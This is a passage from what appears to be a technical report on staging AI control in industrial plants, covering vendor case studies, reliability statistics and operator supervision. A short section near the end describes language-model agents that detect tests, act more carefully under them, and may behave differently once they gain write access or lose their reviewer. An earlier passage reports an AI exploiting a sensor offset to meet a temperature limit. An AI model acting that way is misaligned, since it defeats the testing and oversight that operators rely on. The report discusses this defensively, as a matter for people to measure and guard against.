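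Automating a plant one part at a time limits how much of it a bad controller can affect and lets engineers check whether a new agent disturbs the ones already running. It does not replace a period in which each agent only advises operators, since an agent may still go straight from the simulator to controlling real valves.

In preliminary results, the unit used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. Engineer Live does not say who measured this, over what period or against what baseline. Because the plant reuses its amine, "less amine" could mean that less liquid circulates or that the plant buys less to replace losses.

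Fadhili and ENEOS both built a simulator first, so a plant without one should expect to do the same, even though the algorithm needs no predefined model according to the article.

### Borouge's Ruwais complex

Of the projects in this section, Borouge's in Abu Dhabi gives AI the broadest task and has the least evidence that it works. Honeywell's AI agents are supposed to detect abnormal situations across a control room and correct them on the operators' behalf. Such situations are rare, so a few months of operation provide few chances to test the agents.

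Zawya's *Borouge to develop AI-powered autonomous UAE operations to accelerate growth* (2025) reports that Borouge announced a proof of concept that would deliver the petrochemical industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale operation. Trials followed that year, and the company declared the proof of concept complete in January 2026. According to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the proof of concept took place in a live production environment, and the results "indicate the potential" for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs.

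*Honeywell Introduces Experion Cognition to Deliver Autonomous Control Room Operations* (2026) calls the work at Ruwais a proof of concept and says that Borouge will assess opportunities to scale it up, although Honeywell's process automation chief said at the June launch that Experion Cognition "brings autonomous control rooms into production". The announcement's only performance figure is five to ten minutes of warning, the same as Honeywell reported for its advisory assistant, and it does not measure how well an AI acts at Ruwais.

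Five months later, on 5 November, *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, again described a completed proof of concept and repeated the January percentages, with no new measurements. Borouge regularly uses AI-enabled optimising software on three ethane crackers, but that is a separate system.

### What the figures were compared with

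The table separates Google's data centres from the later trial in commercial buildings, because the quality of the evidence is so different.

| Case | Stages and time | Limits kept | Reported result | Compared with | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, cooling | Two years of tests, advice from 2016, direct control by 2018 | Two layers of checks, narrowed range, ordinary rules as fallback | 12% better at launch, later about 30% | Performance before AI control | Google |
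| Commercial buildings, chiller plants | Three-month live trial at each site | 83 constraints, operator's switch, old controller as fallback | 9% and 13% less energy | A tuned controller on alternate days | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
| ENEOS Materials, two valves | 17 months of preparation including advice, 35 days of control, almost a year of further trial | Level within 5% of target, interlocks, manual operation | 40% less steam for holding the level | Manual control | ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa |
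| Fadhili, acid gas removal | Simulator, then one part of the unit after another; times not given | Existing interlocks | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Not given | Not given |
| Borouge, abnormal situations | Trials in 2025, proof of concept complete by January 2026 | Not given | "Potential" for up to 20% more efficiency | Not given | Borouge and Honeywell |

The percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because what the AI is compared with can change a result as much as the AI does. On the example column, an AI that saves 3% of the steam compared with the operators saves only about 1% compared with the simple rule, which already saves 2%. ENEOS compared its AI with operators, which was reasonable because its simpler controllers had failed. Luo and colleagues compared theirs with rule-based control, and their smaller figures are the most convincing of the five.

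Together, the Google and ENEOS cases are strong evidence that an AI can run a narrow task in a working plant for months under human supervision. The building trials are good evidence that an AI can outperform a decent controller. None of the cases shows that an AI can manage a whole control room or that a plant can run without supervision.

The energy savings are also weak evidence of safety, because a controller can save energy by running closer to a limit. In one of the commercial buildings, the chilled water could be no warmer than 45 °F (about 7 °C). A sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, and the AI learned to set that chiller to 47 °F so that the shared sensor would read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a clever correction for a badly calibrated sensor, which it is if the shared sensor is accurate. If the shared sensor had been reading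 2 °F too low, the same behaviour would have broken the limit while saving energy.

Better evidence would be counts of broken limits, returns to the fallback controller and safety shutdowns, from both before and after the AI was introduced. Luo and colleagues come closest to providing this. They found that the AI kept plant conditions within its limits about as often as the old controller did. Yokogawa reports that "no problems were observed" at ENEOS, but a year without problems is weak evidence about an accident that might happen once in decades.

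### Failed projects and publication bias

*Publication bias* is the tendency for good results to reach the public more often than bad ones. It is a serious worry here because a plant that switches off its AI after disappointing results has little reason to announce it, and the companies that do report results sell the technology or have invested in it. Yokogawa and Honeywell are vendors, and Borouge presented its trial as part of a programme that was meant to generate $575 million in value in 2025.

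Selection like this can make a benefit appear where there is none. Suppose 20 plants try an AI that saves no energy. Weather, feed and maintenance still make their measured savings vary around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About three of the 20 will measure a saving of more than 5% by chance. If only those three publish, readers will see an average saving of about 7.6%.

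ENEOS has kept using its AI for years, which luck alone is unlikely to explain. But public records do not show how many plants tried AI on similar columns and abandoned it.

In the research factory's heating network, by contrast, the AI saved 18% in simulation and nothing in three days of real operation. This was a short academic trial rather than an abandoned industrial project, but the researchers had less to lose by publishing a disappointing result. If they had stopped at the simulation, they would have reported an 18% saving, similar to the figures in vendors' brochures.

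Some vendor figures are estimates published before there are any results to measure. Investing News Network's *Honeywell Technologies Launches Forge Plant Cognition with Dangote* gives an estimate of more than $60 million a year in benefits for a Nigerian refinery. According to the footnotes, the estimate is not guaranteed and excludes installation costs.

Repetition can also make one result look like several. The 40% figure from ENEOS appears in Yokogawa's announcements, in the magazine *Chemical Processing* and in *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, a conference talk by van der Bijl, who works for Yokogawa's American subsidiary. All of these describe the same column, and neither the magazine nor the talk's abstract mentions that the figure covers only the steam used to hold the level.

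It is hard to tell how typical such plants are. Chemical Processing reports a survey by the automation supplier Schneider Electric in which 400 executives at energy and chemical companies rated their own companies' autonomy at an average of 3.52 out of 5, though they may well have been generous. In the same article, the head of a company that sells software to such plants says many of his customers still use paper, binders and walkie-talkies.

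Plant managers considering one of these systems can avoid some of the bias by asking the vendor about every site that installed it, not just the best one. The most useful information would be the share of sites where the AI is still in control two years later and the reasons it was switched off at the others.

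## How much evidence is needed before the next stage

Before the AI moves from approval before action to supervised automatic control, it needs a record whose length depends on what could go wrong and how often the plant can tolerate it. A year may be ample for common faults, such as slightly impure product, but not for rare accidents.

### What a promotion decision needs

Engineers should write the criteria before the trial period begins, as they do with the stopping conditions for tests. For the steam setpoint on the example column, the criteria might be these:

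| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Length of record | A full year of steady running with one frozen model |
| Comparison with operators | At least 2% less steam than operators use without the AI, with equally clean product |
| Interventions | In the last six months, no refused proposal that would have flooded the column |
| Near misses | Pressure difference above 65 millibars no more often than under the operators |
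| Rare conditions | At least 20 feed changes and 10 cooling-water disturbances, plus simulated sensor faults |
| Decision | A safety engineer who does not report to the project approves the move |

Comparing the AI with the operators takes enough events to rule out luck. Suppose the column flooded ten times in the operators' last year and six times in the AI's first. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the AI would still occur about 23% of the time. Steam use varies less and the plant measures it constantly, so comparing the two on steam use takes much less time, and a year of data can be enough.

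Interventions are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, warn against judging self-driving cars by how often the human driver takes over. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly, and sometimes they miss a danger and avoid an accident by luck. A company that the public judges by this number also has a reason to lower it without reducing the danger. On the example column, an operator who refuses 11.8 out of habit adds an intervention, while one who accepts a dangerous 12.4 that happens to cause no harm does not. A falling count may even mean that operators have stopped checking what the AI proposes. Engineers therefore have to examine each refusal, with a simulator if they have a good one.

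Near misses give faster feedback than accidents because they happen more often. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini suggests counting the demands on safety monitors and recording how the monitors respond. The plant could log every time the checking program blocks an increase in steam or the fallback controller takes over. A high count is a good reason not to move to the next stage. Nobody knows exactly how such counts relate to accidents, however, so a low count is not enough to justify moving on.

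The person who decides whether to move to the next stage should not depend on the project's success. Britain's nuclear regulator applies a similar principle to safety arguments, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). The regulator asks developers to show that they built the system well, and also asks for independent confidence-building measures, including statistical testing.

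### The bound from failure-free operation

Call a failure any unplanned shutdown that the AI causes on the example column. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The chance of seeing none in $T$ years is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

A common convention is to rule out any rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies $e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05$, which gives

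$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

One year of 8,000 running hours without a failure therefore rules out only rates above about three failures a year. An AI that shut the column down once a year on average would still have a 37% chance of completing its first year without a failure. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in ten years, the plant needs 30 column-years without a failure, since $3/T = 0.1$ gives $T = 30$. If one failure occurs during that time, the requirement rises to about 47 column-years.

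As Zhao and colleagues explain, when engineers say they have 95% confidence that the true rate is below a bound, they mean that if the rate were above that bound, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound.

The bound also requires a fixed starting date. An AI that averages three failures a year has a 5% chance of getting through a given year without one. But if the team starts the year again after every failure, the AI will eventually complete a year without failure, which takes a little over six years on average. Starting again is reasonable after a real repair, but the repaired AI is then a new system with no record.

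The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant and that neither the conditions nor the system changes. If deposits make flooding more likely towards the end of a cleaning cycle, the rate is not constant, and a trial that starts just after cleaning and ends early will underestimate it. A summer's operation is a poor sample of winter conditions, and Bishop and colleagues warn against using it as one. The checks, the instruments and the operators must stay unchanged as well as the AI, because they are all part of the system.

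Few companies will wait 30 years, but they could run ten similar columns for three years instead. Pooling the results assumes that the columns are alike. If all ten run without a failure, the results support an average of fewer than 0.1 failures per column-year, but all the risk could lie with one column, whose own three years rule out only rates above one a year. Pooling also requires every column to run the same version of the AI, and the failures to be independent. If a faulty update or a bad delivery of feed can disrupt all ten at once, they provide fewer than ten separate tests.

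### Hundreds of successful operations

The same reasoning works for separate operations instead of years. If each operation fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% bound is again about $3/n$.

*Safe-SDL*, a framework for laboratories that AI runs through robots, would let a system move from continuous human monitoring to autonomy within strict limits, with a person on standby, after "typically hundreds of successful operations" without an incident. Three hundred successes in a row suggest only that the failure rate is below about 1% per operation, so a laboratory that performs 50 operations a day could still have a failure every other day.

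A laboratory may accept a higher failure rate if a failure only wastes a sample. If a failure could start a fire, the laboratory might want fewer than one in 10,000 operations to fail, which takes about 30,000 successes to show. The required number of successes should depend on the harm a failure could cause, but *Safe-SDL* gives one typical figure for all kinds of harm. Its rule is still better than promoting a system by calendar date, and it automatically returns a system to a lower level after an incident.

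The figure is even weaker for the example column, because the 300 setpoints the AI issues in 25 hours are far from being 300 separate tests.

### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

For the most dangerous failures, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Meeting the 95% bound for that requirement would take about three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years.

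They also calculated what an observer should expect after a clean test if they began with no opinion about the failure rate. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a year without failures, an observer with no other evidence should give a second such year a probability of only 50%, and ten more a probability of about 9%. Greater confidence has to come from what the observer knew beforehand. For example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

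A good development method can give some reason to believe that a new system will be reliable, but not enough. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, an observer who had no earlier opinion of it should put the chance that the eleventh will also be reliable enough at 11/12, or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance that it won't be is far too high for an aircraft.

Finding and fixing faults also becomes less effective over time, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In test data from one command and control system, raising the estimated mean time to failure from 289 to 1,054 took nearly twelve times as much total testing. Each repair can also introduce a new fault.

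Faster computers have not removed the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that their basic message was still valid, although they had never claimed one numerical limit for all systems. Simulation makes very long tests practical, but it is then uncertain whether the simulated environment is accurate and whether the test software recognises failures.

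Most of a plant's requirements for a steam AI are much less strict than a limit of less than one rupture in 10,000 years. A company with enough columns could collect 30 column-years of operating data, but not the 30,000 it would need to show that the AI meets that limit. The separate safety system has to provide the protection against ruptures, and the plant's case for the AI should not depend on such a strong claim.

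### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they run it. *Bayesian inference* combines that earlier belief, the *prior*, with the test results. The prior normally has to include a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody really has. People often pick a mathematically convenient curve instead, and when the tests produce few or no failures, that choice can largely determine the answer.

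*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires engineers to state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the AI causes no more than one failure in 1,000 years. Many priors fit such a statement. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, the method updates all of them with the test results and reports the most pessimistic conclusion.

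For a clean record, the result from Zhao and colleagues takes this form when failures are rare:

$$C = \frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon T}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon T} + (1-\theta)e^{-pT}}$$

$C$ is the confidence that the failure rate is below $p$ after $T$ years without a failure, and $\theta$ is the prior confidence that the rate is no higher than $\epsilon$, which is much lower than $p$. The worst case assigns probability $\theta$ to a rate of exactly $\epsilon$, the highest rate consistent with that prior confidence, and the remaining $1-\theta$ to a rate of $p$, where an inadequate system is hardest to tell from a good one.

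If the plant wants 95% confidence in fewer than one failure in ten years, and engineers are already 90% confident that the AI is a hundred times better than that, they need about 7.5 failure-free column-years instead of 30. With only 10% prior confidence, they need about 52. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show that a car causes no more fatal accidents than the average American driver, the ordinary 95% calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. With 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times better, their method requires 69 million, and with 10% it requires 476 million.

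The saving is therefore justified only if the prior is. Zhao and colleagues would base the prior largely on simple safety functions that contain no machine learning, because engineers can verify those by conventional methods. On the example column, the equivalent is the checking program and the fallback controller. Even so, engineers should be modest about their prior confidence. Bishop and colleagues recall that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, and that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. Both had gone through expensive development and verification.

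An independent reviewer should probably spend more time on the 90% figure than on the rest of the calculation, because it is the easiest number to adjust until the answer is convenient. The method also cannot justify a stricter claim than the prior supports. If engineers state a belief only about one failure in 1,000 years, no amount of operation without failures will justify a claim of one in 2,000.

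### Widening use gradually

Plant operators deciding about next year need to know how likely the AI is to fail during that year, not its failure rate over its whole life. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini based a method on this narrower question, first in 2021 and more fully in their 2022 paper. The method formalises what careful organisations already do when they start small and expand as long as nothing goes wrong.

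Let $P$ be the prior probability that the system has no fault that could cause a failure, and let $k$ be the planned future operation as a multiple of the clean operation so far. If a fault does exist, let $y$ be the chance that it would have stayed hidden until now. The guaranteed chance of no failure in the planned period is the lowest value, over all possible $y$, of

$$\frac{P + (1-P)\,y^{1+k}}{P + (1-P)\,y}$$

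With $P = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, the lowest value is 0.94. After one year without a failure on the example column, the probability of five more such years is therefore at least 94%. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 2.7 years. It has a 69% chance of staying hidden for one year but only a 16% chance of staying hidden for the next five. A fault that caused failures more often would probably have shown up already, and one that caused them less often would be more likely to stay hidden in future.

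The answer depends heavily on the prior. These figures from Bishop and colleagues, converted to the example column, are for 95% confidence in no failure:

| Prior probability of no such fault | Further operation after one clean year |
|---|---|
| 92% | 5 years |
| 82% | 1 year |
| 50% | 0.2 years, or 1,600 hours |
| 7% | 0.04 years, or 320 hours |

A company with a prior of 92% could run the AI on one column for a year and then on five columns for another year. After those six column-years without a failure, it could run the AI on 30 columns for the next year. At each stage, it would have at least 95% confidence of avoiding a failure.

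Most of that confidence comes from the prior. With a prior of 92%, the guaranteed chance of no failure never falls below 92%, however far ahead the company looks. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the method "does not create evidence out of thin air". If the honest prior is 50%, the same fivefold expansion guarantees only a 65% chance of no failure. A company that overstated its prior could therefore run a 35% risk while believing it was running 5%. With gradual expansion, a hidden fault may at least appear while few columns depend on the AI.

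Expansion also shortens the time for which a past record supports confidence. In one hypothetical example, five industrial vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap. Those 120 vehicle-months support confidence in another 600, which would take the original fleet ten years. If ten new vehicles then start work every month, the fleet completes those 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year extends this to 15.4 months. A company installing AI on many columns could use the same calculation to choose its pace.

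Bishop and colleagues think the method suits vehicles in factories and mines, which do narrow tasks in controlled surroundings and seldom change. The method is harder to apply to a learned model, because few engineers would claim that such a model has no faults. They can instead claim a very low failure rate, as long as the planned period is short enough for that rate to add almost nothing to the risk. On the column, a claim of no faults is more believable for the small checking program, but even this program could permit a flood without any programming error if deposits changed how the column responds.

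A single failure disproves the claim that the system has no faults and removes all confidence based on that claim. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a sufficiently safe system should have no mishaps.

### Changes that undo the evidence

Retraining creates a new system, even if the developers intended only an improvement. Suppose engineers have just reached 95% confidence in the old steam AI after 7.5 clean column-years. In the model that Zhao and colleagues use for new versions, engineers who are 99% sure that the retrained AI is no worse need about two more clean column-years to make the same claim for it. If they are only 80% sure, they need about 19, which is more than they needed for the original AI. The strong prior applied to the old version, so for the new one they can rely only on the weaker belief that it is no worse. Plants therefore need to control retraining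 as strictly as promotion to the next stage.

New conditions have a similar effect. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating how well machine-learning components perform, gives each situation its own failure probability because an overall rate can hide a high rate in one situation. Suppose the column ran on a heavy feed for 200 hours last year without failing. That record rules out only failure rates above $3/200$, or 1.5% per hour. If a new supplier raises heavy feed to 2,000 hours a year, last year's record is compatible with up to 30 failures a year on that feed. The other 7,800 hours without failures do not help unless engineers can show that the AI handles both feeds equally well.

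Promotion removes the operators' approval step, but the record from the earlier stage reflects the AI and the operators together. Suppose ten columns complete a total of 30 column-years without a failure while operators approve each action beforehand. That record supports a rate of fewer than one failure per column in ten years. If the operators refused 19 of every 20 dangerous proposals, the AI alone could cause 20 times as many failures, or two per column each year. Engineers should therefore count a dangerous proposal as a failure of the AI even when an operator refused it. They also cannot assume that operators will keep catching 19 in 20. Zhao and colleagues expect drivers to become worse at taking over as a self-driving system improves, because they pay less attention and trust it more.

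The new stage needs its own performance record, and a plant can limit the risk while it collects one. For example, the steam AI could start supervised automatic control on day shifts only, within a range of 11.8 to 12.2 tonnes an hour. Engineers would widen the range and add night shifts as the AI accumulated hours without problems.

Language-model agents may be able to tell when they are being tested, a problem that more testing may not solve. A steam model receives temperatures, pressures and flows, and it responds to the same numbers in the same way whether or not it is being tested. An agent reads instructions, file names and messages, any of which may reveal a test. If it then behaves more carefully, its successes come under different conditions from those in service, so the $3/n$ bound no longer applies to its real work.

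Engineers can make tests more like ordinary work, and can check samples of real work unannounced. But an agent may also notice when it gains write access or loses its reviewer, and could then behave in ways that never appeared in its record. A plant should therefore set an agent's permissions by the damage the agent could do if its test record is misleading. An agent that has successfully drafted 3,000 work orders could reasonably start filing routine ones itself, provided it still cannot change an alarm or a setpoint.

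## Keeping people able to supervise and take over

Approval before action and supervised automatic control both depend on an operator who can recognise a bad setpoint and, if necessary, run the column by hand. After a year of the AI choosing the steam flow, the operator may be worse at both tasks.

### What automation leaves for the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how process plant designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate. Operators also have to step in when something abnormal happens. But the machine now makes the frequent, easy decisions that used to give them the practice they needed for the hard ones.

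An experienced operator changes a flow with a few well-timed moves, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring the process may perform like a beginner. They will also probably have to take over when something has gone wrong with the plant.

Operators also lose their knowledge of the process, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practical experience. She reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which later operators would not have. The first people to supervise the steam AI will have spent years choosing 96 setpoints a shift, but someone who joins three years later may never have chosen one. Good supervision in the first year is therefore weak evidence that supervision will still be good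 in the tenth.

Operators also need *situation awareness*, which is knowing the state of the plant, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who is interrupted by an alarm while doing other work doesn't have that time.

Just watching the screens is a poor way to stay aware. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms therefore have to do the routine monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. A controller can also mask a fault by correcting for it. If the example column's steam valve slowly clogs, the flow controller opens it further, and the flow stays at 12.0 tonnes an hour until the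 valve is fully open. An alarm on how far the valve is open would reveal the clogging much earlier than an alarm on the flow.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself, can affect even experts whose skills are fully intact. An operator may approve more steam for a flooding column because the AI proposed it, or may not look at the pressure difference because no alarm has sounded. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts moved about halfway towards an AI's estimate.

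### Experiments with failing automation

Much of the experimental evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later reply to critics by the same researchers (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues), summarises and defends it. In the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, more automation improves results while the automation works but makes them worse when it fails.

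For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated, then compared this order with the order of the results. A correlation of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better results, and −1 that it always went with worse ones. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine work (16 experiments) and −0.34 for work after the automation had broken down and people had to do the task themselves (nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation, while the results for workload were mixed.

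The harm seemed greatest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. On the example column, the AI makes this change as soon as it recommends a setpoint instead of only estimating the impurity, so the problem may start during the advice stage. In experiments that made this change, the correlation for manual work after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them measured it.

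Most of the 18 experiments used students. *Novices as models of expert operators*, using evidence from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission test facility, concludes that students can stand in for experts when researchers look for safety concerns about workload. This gives some reassurance about the workload results but little about takeovers, where the concern is that experts' skills may fade.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, got quite different results when they tested licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, but the expected effects on workload and on performance during a failure did not appear.

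Two other simulator studies also found no drop in human performance with automation. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), describes a 2009 study in which automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to 50% power, while operators helped when systems failed. The researchers found 17 probable cases in the data where crews had lost track of the plant. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. In the other study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance during failures, though most participants were engineers working alone.

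Wickens and colleagues' strongest objection to the 2020 paper is that the failure it simulated was a stuck valve in the plant, while the computer support kept working. Such support may well help people manage a plant fault, but this doesn't show how they cope when the support itself gives bad advice.

They also question the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important rather than their current values. The improvement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), and the measure was one of six listed in the slides. The operators reported more trouble being out of the loop as automation increased. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a drop in performance.

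These objections weaken the nuclear result, but they don't show that the lumberjack effect holds in real control rooms. Wickens and colleagues call that question open. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind. If so, laboratory tasks would be a poor guide to any control room, and by the same reasoning a nuclear simulator may be a poor guide to a distillation column.

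For the example column, equipment failures and AI failures need separate tests. If a feed pump stops while the steam AI is working properly, the AI may make the operator's job easier. If the AI is adding steam to a flooding column, the operator has to realise that the AI is the problem. A plant can test its own crews on both failures in a simulator, and it would learn more from the results than from either side of this debate.

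### Enough time to approve and take over

Some kinds of supervision are impossible however skilled the operator is. Suppose one operator has to approve the AI's proposals for eight processes, each with 12 proposals an hour. That is 96 proposals an hour, or one every 37.5 seconds, which leaves no time for other work.

| Time to check one proposal | Time needed for 96 proposals | Processes one operator can cover in 15 minutes of each hour |
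|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 16 minutes | 7 |
| 20 seconds | 32 minutes | 3 |
| 37.5 seconds | 60 minutes | 2 |
| 60 seconds | 96 minutes | 1 |

To check a steam proposal properly, an operator has to look at the feed, the pressure difference and the recent trend, which could easily take a minute. At a minute each, checking the proposals for all eight processes would take 96 minutes per hour. The operator can let proposals lapse or accept them unread, and accepting them is easier. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made performance worse because the operator still made every decision and also had to check the computer.

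A similar calculation shows whether an operator can take over in time. Suppose a disturbance brings a process to a dangerous limit in four minutes. The operator needs one minute to notice it, three to work out the cause and one to act, or five in total. Human supervision therefore cannot be the safeguard against this disturbance. Even an alarm that removed the first minute would leave no time for the process to respond.

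The fallback controller or the safety system has to handle such a disturbance automatically. Bainbridge reached the same conclusion about failures that develop within seconds. She wrote that nobody should build the process if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

When 15 minutes are available, the plant should plan for its slowest plausible response, even if the average is five minutes, because the operator may be dealing with another column when the alarm sounds. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, count adequate time as part of meaningful human control, along with the ability to make an informed choice. People can provide such control over slow problems, such as an impurity that rises gradually over several laboratory results.

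### Manual running and simulator drills

Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, but she did not test this. On the example column, half an hour per shift comes to 500 hours a year. If the AI saves 3% of the steam, or 0.36 tonnes an hour, running the column manually for those hours gives up about 180 of the 2,880 tonnes the AI would otherwise save in a year.

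Half an hour of manual control uses little extra steam, but it is too short for this column. The operator would choose six setpoints and hand back control long before the laboratory reported on the product. Running one whole shift in 16 by hand uses the same amount of extra steam and lets the operator see most of the results. If five operators each work 1,600 hours a year, each would get about one manual shift a month. The manual shifts also provide a current record of how well operators do without the AI, which engineers need for the comparison before each promotion.

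Most manual shifts will be uneventful, so they give little practice with emergencies. If the column floods ten times a year, each of the five operators sees about two of them. A simulated flood every month would give each operator six times as much practice, and the plant could time their responses for the takeover calculation.

The simulator does not always have to be expensive. According to Bainbridge, a very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need an accurate one to learn fast reactions. If they have to recognise a fault from how it develops, they also need a simulator that shows the process changing over time. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies as well as specific responses. For example, an operator could learn to cut the steam as soon as the readings stop making sense, then look for the cause.

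The drills should include cases in which the AI is wrong and cases in which it is right but looks odd. Operators who only practise with a failing AI will learn to switch it off whenever it surprises them. During a successful trial at ENEOS Materials, the AI moved the valves in ways that worried the operators.

The need for training can grow as the AI improves. Operators who deal with problems every day stay in practice by doing their job. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, might require the greatest investment in training.

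### Proposals that people can check

An explanation beside a recommendation could help the operator judge it. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found benefits from making automation's behaviour visible when it controlled individual components. A third experiment, with automation that carried out the steps of a procedure, did not reproduce these benefits. Skraaning and Jamieson caution against assuming that the principle works for automation that behaves like an agent. An AI that sets one steam flow is probably closer to the automation for which they found benefits than a language-model agent that works through a start-up sequence.

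An explanation can also make a bad proposal more convincing. On the flooding column, "more steam because impurity is rising" would accurately describe the AI's reasoning and lead the operator to agree. The screen should therefore also show the evidence against the proposal, here the rising pressure difference. Explanations are also useful after a failure. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) say in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that plant owners and regulators must be able to trace what the automation did.

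Bainbridge argued that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, an explanation is not enough, and the computer must make the decisions by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if another way would be more efficient. A plant that wants people to check an AI's decisions before approving them may therefore have to accept a slower or simpler AI.

The plant can also ask for fewer approvals that each cover more. Instead of approving 96 setpoints an hour, the operator of eight processes could approve one range per process for the next hour, such as steam between 11.7 and 11.9. At two minutes each, this takes 16 minutes of every hour. Between approvals, however, the AI acts by itself. This is supervised automatic control with an hourly check, so the AI needs the evidence for that stage. The calculation shows only that operators would have time to check the ranges properly,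 so the plant would have to measure whether they do.

Planting errors is one way to measure how well operators catch bad proposals. A program occasionally displays a deliberately bad proposal, records whether the operator refuses it, and never carries it out. If operators catch 34 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 85%. If they catch 30 of 30, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

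Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors should therefore be rare. One every ten shifts would give 100 tests a year among 96,000 proposals. Operators should know the tests exist, and the screen should reveal each one immediately afterwards. People who expect tests may check more carefully, so the measured catch rate is probably too high. Under supervised automatic control, nobody approves individual setpoints, so engineers should test for missed errors in a simulator instead of putting bad setpoints into a working column.

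### Moving from "in" to "on" the loop

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecommunications, banking, defence and energy about generative AI in software engineering. The results therefore apply only loosely to plants. Humans usually reviewed the AI's output before any action was taken. Many interviewees expected to move people "on" the loop, where they monitor and intervene only when necessary, but few organisations had done so.

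A consultant who works on underwater vehicles for energy companies wanted to keep people in the loop at first, then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. He also described a case in which engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle, and an automatic emergency stop ended the run.

According to the interviews, AI output in software companies was growing faster than people could check it. A plant could end up in the same position and drop approvals because its operators can't keep up. That would be a bad reason to drop them, because the operators' workload doesn't show whether the AI is reliable enough to act without approval.

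Most interviewees described organisations where skills were eroding or where nobody managed AI's effects on them. One said that AI made senior engineers more productive but that juniors lacked the understanding to check its output. None described an established programme for training people and redesigning jobs. Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, so their answers don't measure how common the problem is. Still, it resembles Bainbridge's concern about the next generation of operators. Companies may be moving people into supervision while fewer of them can intervene.

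*To automate or not to automate* (2023) proposes avoiding the supervisory role. Under its "cliff-edge" principle, a company automates a task only once the automation can take it over completely, and a person stays in control until then. This is a serious objection to supervised automatic control, the stage that relies most on a person whose main job is to watch.

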